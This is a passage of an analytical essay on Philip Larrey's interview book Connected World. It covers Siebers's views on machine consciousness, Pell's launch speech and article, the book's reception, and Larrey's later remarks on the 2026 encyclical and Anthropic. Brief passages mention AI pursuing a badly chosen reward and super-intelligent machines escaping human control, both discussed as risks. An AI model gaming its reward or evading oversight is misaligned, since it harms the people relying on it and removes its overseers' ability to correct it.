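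Siebers has a better argument about symbols. He says that people constantly use words to stand for other things without being able to explain how. When Larrey objects that machines manipulate symbols too, Siebers answers that they do so only for someone who already understands the symbol. A calculator's display means four apples to the shopper who reads it but nothing to the calculator. Siebers thinks that letting one thing stand for another is a function of consciousness, and perhaps is consciousness itself.

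He defines consciousness as any first-person state, such as feeling pain, and does not see how a description from outside could ever explain one. This leads him close to panpsychism, the view that everything has some basic form of consciousness. He admits that many philosophers would find this unacceptable because it implies that even electrons are at least potentially conscious.

The idea that some form of consciousness is in all matter also makes Siebers's doubts about machines harder to defend. He says a conscious machine would be close to a miracle, almost a creation out of nothing. But if the idea is right, the computer's matter already has some form of consciousness, and an engineer would not be starting from nothing. The problem would be how to organise what is there, which is also the problem a panpsychist faces with brains. Siebers partly recognises this, since he says there is no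 conclusive reason to call a conscious machine impossible, and that people may need to become more sensitive to the life in all things before they can see it in machines.

Larrey then suggests, in an idea he calls controversial, that if people built a sufficiently complex machine, "God would endow it with a soul" and it would become conscious. He doesn't believe that complexity alone produces consciousness. He compares this with fertilisation in a laboratory, where people arrange the matter and, on the Catholic view, God still supplies the soul. Siebers asks whether God would want to do this or would have to. Larrey answers that God has chosen to be bound by the laws of nature, but Siebers doubts that those laws are fixed.

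Larrey acknowledges that an atheist engineer would look at the same machine and claim to have created its consciousness. No observation could show which of them was right. The idea is also hard to reconcile with his academic chapter of the same year, in which he argues that machine intelligence will always differ in nature from ours. In *Connected World*, he tells Siebers that Catholics should stop saying a machine will never be conscious and should examine all the possibilities.

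### Siebers's argument after ChatGPT

Some of what Siebers said was about what machines can do, and the evidence on that has since changed. He called understanding natural language a huge obstacle and doubted that DeepMind had any new insight into it. He expected that more computing power would make machines' use of language more like ours, and that the result might look a lot like intelligence. The language models of 2025 and 2026 do much more than resemble intelligence. They learn from patterns in text, and they can translate, explain jokes and follow long arguments. If Siebers meant that no system trained on such patterns could do these things, he was wrong.

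Some philosophers accept this and still deny that the models understand. Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* (2023), argue that much of the meaning of words lies in common patterns of use, so a model can reproduce a good deal of it without having a mind. They reject part of Siebers's claim by allowing that statistics can capture some meaning, but they keep his distinction between a speaker and a machine that processes language.

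The other part of his argument concerns experience, and a model's performance does not settle it. A model trained on millions of human descriptions of pain will produce convincing ones whether or not it feels anything. In the conversation *It from Bit from Chit* (Footnotes2Plato, 2025), Robert Prentner, who like Siebers draws on the philosophers Leibniz and Whitehead, recalls finding early versions of ChatGPT underwhelming and later models impressive. He still does not think that experience emerges from computation, a view that the models' fluency neither supports nor undermines.

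Noema's *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture* helps explain why people treat the two issues as one. It traces the sharp distinction between humans and machines to the 1630s and lists what later thinkers considered uniquely human, including language, creativity and consciousness. Machines now use language well, but nobody has shown that they are conscious.

Piero Scaruffi uses "self-awareness" in his remark about dogs and people for knowing that one knows. That could mean keeping track of what one knows and how reliable it is, which a program can do to some degree, or it could mean having an experience of knowing. His example separates self-awareness from feeling, since a dog that never reflects on its knowledge can presumably still feel pain. He also concludes that consciousness can't be artificial, but the summary gives no argument for this.

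### Five years or a century

The executives and Sandberg disagreed more about how far ahead to look than about what AI could do. D'Asaro Biondo said that Google had no defined long-term vision and regarded five years as a very long time. It listened to its users, made something that solved a problem for them and then tried to earn money from it. Schmidt likewise placed the hard questions about AI beyond the next few years. Looking only a few years ahead and fixing faults as users report them is a sensible way to improve a map or a search engine, but it fails for the risks Sandberg studied, because a large enough catastrophe would leave no survivors to correct the mistake.

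Siebers had worked on scenario planning at the oil company Shell. Planners describe several futures that present trends could lead to, without trying to predict which will happen, and ask whether a decision would hold up in all of them. He acknowledged the method's limits. His team had worked on scenarios for two or three years before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and none of them included anything similar.

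He accused Bostrom and the transhumanists, who want to use technology to enhance human beings, of creating a new division between those who can afford enhancement and those who can't. Sandberg, who studies enhancement, belonged to that circle. One of Penguin's two descriptions of the book names Sandberg alongside Sorrell and Schmidt. The one on Penguin's own site replaces him with Lévy, so it names only executives.

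Siebers's doubts about machine consciousness also do not reduce the danger Sandberg described. A program that means nothing by its words can still pursue a badly chosen reward, and Stuxnet wrecked centrifuges without understanding what they were for. Aitel expected people to get used to living with AI, as they had with nuclear weapons, but Sandberg thought that people accept unthinkable risks because they are used to them.

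## How the book was received and what Larrey did next

Most of the published response to *Connected World* came from people with ties to its author, his church or the book itself. Their praise may be sincere, but it is weak evidence of whether the interviewees were right.

### Endorsements and the launch

Penguin prints two endorsements, both by Catholic clergymen. James Martin, an American Jesuit writer (not the Oxford donor of the same name), calls the book "thoughtful, provocative and engrossing" and recommends it to anyone who wants to know what life will be like in ten years. Martin promises more than the Google executives did, since they mostly looked only a few years ahead.

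The other endorsement is by Cardinal George Pell, who then headed the Vatican's Secretariat for the Economy, roughly its finance ministry. He recommends the book to people who, like him, "need to be introduced to this brave new world". He could judge it as an introduction, but he said he had no specialised knowledge of AI or automation.

Pell also spoke at the launch, held at Vatican Radio's headquarters on 28 March 2017. Vatican Radio reported that he called these conversations "particularly appropriate to a Catholic university", because such universities have kept a very old "system of meaning" on which Western life still partly rests. This is a reason for a Lateran professor to hold conversations about the future, but it isn't evidence that the book is good.

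Christopher Altieri told the audience that the most important thing about the book was "its existence", since readers seldom get to hear powerful people "think out loud". Schmidt's remarks about software that could silence a preacher partly support his point. But Altieri was one of the speakers in the book, and his employer, Vatican Radio, held the event and then reported on it. The station was open about the connection, calling him "our own Chris Altieri". Altieri also recorded a conversation with Larrey about the book for the podcast *Thinking with the Church*.

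### Cardinal Pell on robots and work

News reports of the launch were mostly about Pell. Arocho Esteves (2017), in *Cardinal Pell talks technology, Trump, Brexit at book presentation*, describes the book in one sentence and devotes the rest of the article to the cardinal. Pell had said that Brexit and Trump's election showed that elite opinion doesn't always prevail with voters. The Catholic Herald connected his remarks with Theresa May's recent letter notifying the European Union that Britain was leaving. Crux (2017) named Schmidt and Sorrell but reported nothing that either man says in the book.

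In June Pell published an article in the Catholic Herald that repeats much of the speech, in places word for word. His endorsement, speech and article are therefore all one person's opinion. In the article, Pell calls *Connected World* "useful", mentions it once more near the end, and names none of the people Larrey interviewed. He doesn't criticise the book or discuss any of its arguments.

Pell was not much worried that "malign super-intelligent robots" would escape human control, because Christians believe in a good and reasonable Creator and so are slow to believe the very worst. He worried more about what evil people would do with such machines. But in the same passage he says that original sin leaves every human being flawed and should make Christians sceptical. That includes the people who build and supervise the machines, which is a reason to doubt that they will keep control. Pell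 also doubted that anyone could build a robot able to choose between good and evil. Sandberg had already told Larrey that a machine can be dangerous without being a moral agent, so this doubt is not much comfort.

Pell relied on an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that machines could fully take over only about 5% of existing jobs, but could do at least 30% of the activities in 60% of jobs. An earlier McKinsey study found that the internet had destroyed 500,000 jobs in France over fifteen years and created 1.2 million, or 2.4 for each one lost. Pell pointed out that the new jobs require education and an ability to learn that not everyone has. He also retold a story in which a factory owner tells a union leader that robots never strike, and the union leader replies that they won't buy any cars either.

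One of Larrey's figures is wrong. He wrote that the economists Angus Deaton and Anne Case had found 490,000 extra suicides among white American men with a high-school education between 1999 and 2013. Their figure was 488,500 deaths from all causes, including suicide, among white men and women aged 45 to 54. Those deaths would have been avoided if death rates had kept falling as before.

Pell wrote that driverless taxis were a threat for "10 years' time. Perhaps." Schmidt had been too optimistic about them, but Waymo opened its service to the public a little over three years after Pell's article, so Pell was too cautious.

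At the launch, Pell had raised a harder question that he left out of the article. Pope John Paul II had taught that work has dignity and that the best of what people make will somehow pass into the world to come. Pell wondered whether this teaching belonged to a "doomed" view of the world if machines would do most of the work. He asked whether a democracy would ever accept an inactive majority living on an allowance, and he expected the recipients to be "unhappy dependents". As far as the Schmidt chapter and the Principus summary show, none of the executives discussed this.

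### Reviews, talks and the Italian edition

Larrey's CV lists three other articles about the book. Monsignor Carlo Polvani wrote "Un mondo connesso" ("A connected world") for L'Osservatore Romano, the Vatican's newspaper. The Italian magazine Formiche published a piece on 22 April 2017 with a title about what Schmidt and Sorrell say. The CV lists this piece alongside a presentation at a study-abroad centre in Rome where Larrey taught. The Straits Times of Singapore ran "How machines will change the future" on 21 May, in the investment pages of its business section.

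The CV lists only the Singapore article as a review, and that newspaper is the only one of the three without an obvious connection to Rome. The CV links to the articles without quoting them, so it does not show what the writers praised or criticised. Principus is also outside church circles, but its summary does not assess the speakers' views. A search for academic reviews and citations of the book found none.

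Larrey had more success as a speaker. In April 2017 he presented the book on three successive days at Harvard Business School, MIT's Sloan School of Management and Boston College. He went on to present it in Turin, Milan, Paris and Udine, and in December at the presidential palace in Malta. These invitations show interest in the subject, but not necessarily approval of the book. In 2018 he taught a short course in Rome for the part of Boston College that had hosted him, and in January 2024 he joined its faculty.

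Mondadori, Italy's largest publisher, published the Italian edition, *Dove inizia il futuro* ("Where the Future Begins"), in 2018. Closer To Truth's *Fr. Philip Larrey* describes it as a translation of *Connected World*, but its subtitle attributes less power over the future to the speakers. The English subtitle calls them "those who are shaping it", while the Italian one describes conversations about what awaits us with people "working on our tomorrow" and doesn't mention virtual wars.

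### The Charter of Digital Values

The interviews were supposed to lead to a practical document, the "Charter of Digital Values". According to Rome Reports' *Where are Christian values in technology?* (2017), people from several professions were discussing the values that mattered in their fields and would combine them in the charter, to be presented in Rome that October. Larrey's own list included transparency, honesty, privacy and data security. He also wanted designers to adapt technology to people rather than the reverse, an idea close to Don Norman's subject. Derrick de Kerckhove, a professor at the University of Toronto, predicted that the values that survived would be "the Catholic, Christian values".

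The charter does not seem to have appeared on schedule. Larrey's CV is detailed enough to include online school talks, but it lists no event for October 2017 and does not mention a charter. The project may have dropped it or presented it without him.

Such a charter would have been hard to write well. Almost everyone approves of both transparency and privacy, but they conflict, for example over the right to be forgotten. A list of values without rules for which one takes priority, and when, leaves the decision to companies such as Google.

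The Vatican got a document of this kind in February 2020, when the Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, with Microsoft and IBM among the first signatories. Its principles include transparency, security and privacy. Larrey praised it in his 2024 interview with Boston College and credited it to Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then the academy's president. He argued that the Church could help shape rules for AI because no universally accepted ones existed.

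### Larrey in his own voice

Larrey's next book, *Artificial Humanity* (2019), contains no interviews. Its subtitle is "An Essay on the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence", and Larrey (2019), in *Posts by Fr. Philip Larrey*, describes it as a philosophical, anthropological "and even 'futuristic'" analysis. In it, he publicly takes up the work he had mostly kept out of the interviews in *Connected World*. An Italian version of his academic chapter on super-human intelligence came out in 2018.

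For *Artificial Humanity*, Larrey returned to IF Press, which had published his first interviews. Penguin and Mondadori had published *Connected World*, which had Schmidt's name in it. Even so, Closer To Truth reports that a Chinese translation of *Artificial Humanity* featured at the Hong Kong Book Fair.

### Between the companies and the Vatican

Much of Larrey's later work involved the contacts that had made the interviews possible. He chairs Humanity 2.0, a non-profit that works with the Vatican to remove obstacles to human flourishing and has held forums at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. In January 2020 he spoke on panels in Davos during the World Economic Forum, and in February 2022 he introduced a Humanity 2.0 event at the Nasdaq exchange in New York. In November 2021 he appeared on a panel about transport and AI with D'Asaro Biondo, one of the book's interviewees, who had by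 then left Google for the Italian cloud company Noovle.

Larrey sits on the advisory board of Magisterium AI, a chatbot that answers questions about Catholic teaching and has users in more than 150 countries. When Boston College asked what concerned him about it, he replied that he had always supported it and that its developers were "very talented people who are familiar with the risks", but he named none of the risks. One risk is that a chatbot can give a wrong answer about doctrine as fluently as a right one, and someone who needs to ask may not notice. Critics who find Larrey too easy on technology executives could also cite this answer, though he was now speaking as an adviser to the company.

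### The encyclical of 2026

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) about human dignity in the age of AI. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, sat beside him. Larrey told Angelus that the document was more about the Church's social teaching than about AI, and that its two chapters on AI were "not terribly specific". He said Leo had framed it as a sequel to *Rerum Novarum*, the 1891 encyclical on capital and labour. This framing made work central again, a subject on which Pell had wondered whether Catholic teaching was out of date.

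Larrey now says that people are already losing their jobs to AI, the opposite of what Schmidt told him in 2016. He says people in the industry have been giving warnings for at least five or six years, so he does not blame the companies for a lack of warning. If the losses catch you unaware, he says, "it's kind of your own fault". That may be fair to a government or a university, but a young customer-service worker could have heard every warning and still had no way to save the job.

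Larrey also worries about what AI does to students, as Bill Shores had worried about Google. He cited a recent MIT study as "empirical evidence" that heavier use of AI goes with a decline in cognitive ability. He didn't name the study, but if he meant the MIT Media Lab's well-known 2025 essay-writing experiment, the evidence is weaker than he suggested. The experiment had 54 participants, and those who wrote with ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions while writing. This measures how hard they were working on the essay and can't show that they had lost an ability.

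Larrey said he had heard "nothing" about the encyclical from his contacts in Silicon Valley. He expected many of them to ignore it because it was long, full of quotations from earlier popes and written in what he calls "Vaticanese". He was at least partly wrong, since McLellan (2026), in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*, reports that three months later it was still gaining support among technology leaders and policymakers. But neither of the two people in that headline runs an AI company. Larrey had wanted Sam Altman, Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg beside the pope, and Gates's endorsement does not show that any of them has read the encyclical or would change a product because of it.

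Larrey's sharpest disagreement is with Anthropic, over consciousness. Dario Amodei, who heads the company, had said he couldn't rule out that its chatbot Claude was conscious, and by Larrey's account the company reconsidered eliminating an older version for that reason. Larrey objects that this "assumes that these machines are already in some sense self-aware". But taking a precaution because something might be true doesn't require assuming that it is.

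In *Connected World*, Larrey suggested to Siebers that God might give a machine a soul and that Catholics should stop saying "never". His view has since hardened, and he now says that only human beings have self-awareness, because of the immortal soul. He still advises against telling Silicon Valley that a machine will never be conscious, but for a tactical reason: "that's what they're going to try and do."

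Larrey expects the gap with Anthropic to close by itself, because AI systems will seem "less and less" conscious as they develop. He had predicted the opposite a few weeks earlier, at a conference at DePaul University in Chicago. Gervasini reports in *DePaul University conference on Pope Leo draws conversation about AI, human dignity* that Larrey said people will attribute consciousness to machines that behave as if they had it, and that this becomes more likely as the machines grow more sophisticated. The Chicago prediction is better reasoned, because systems that imitate conscious behaviour more closely will convince more people, whether or not they are conscious. Larrey gave no argument for the other prediction, and added, "At least that's my hope."
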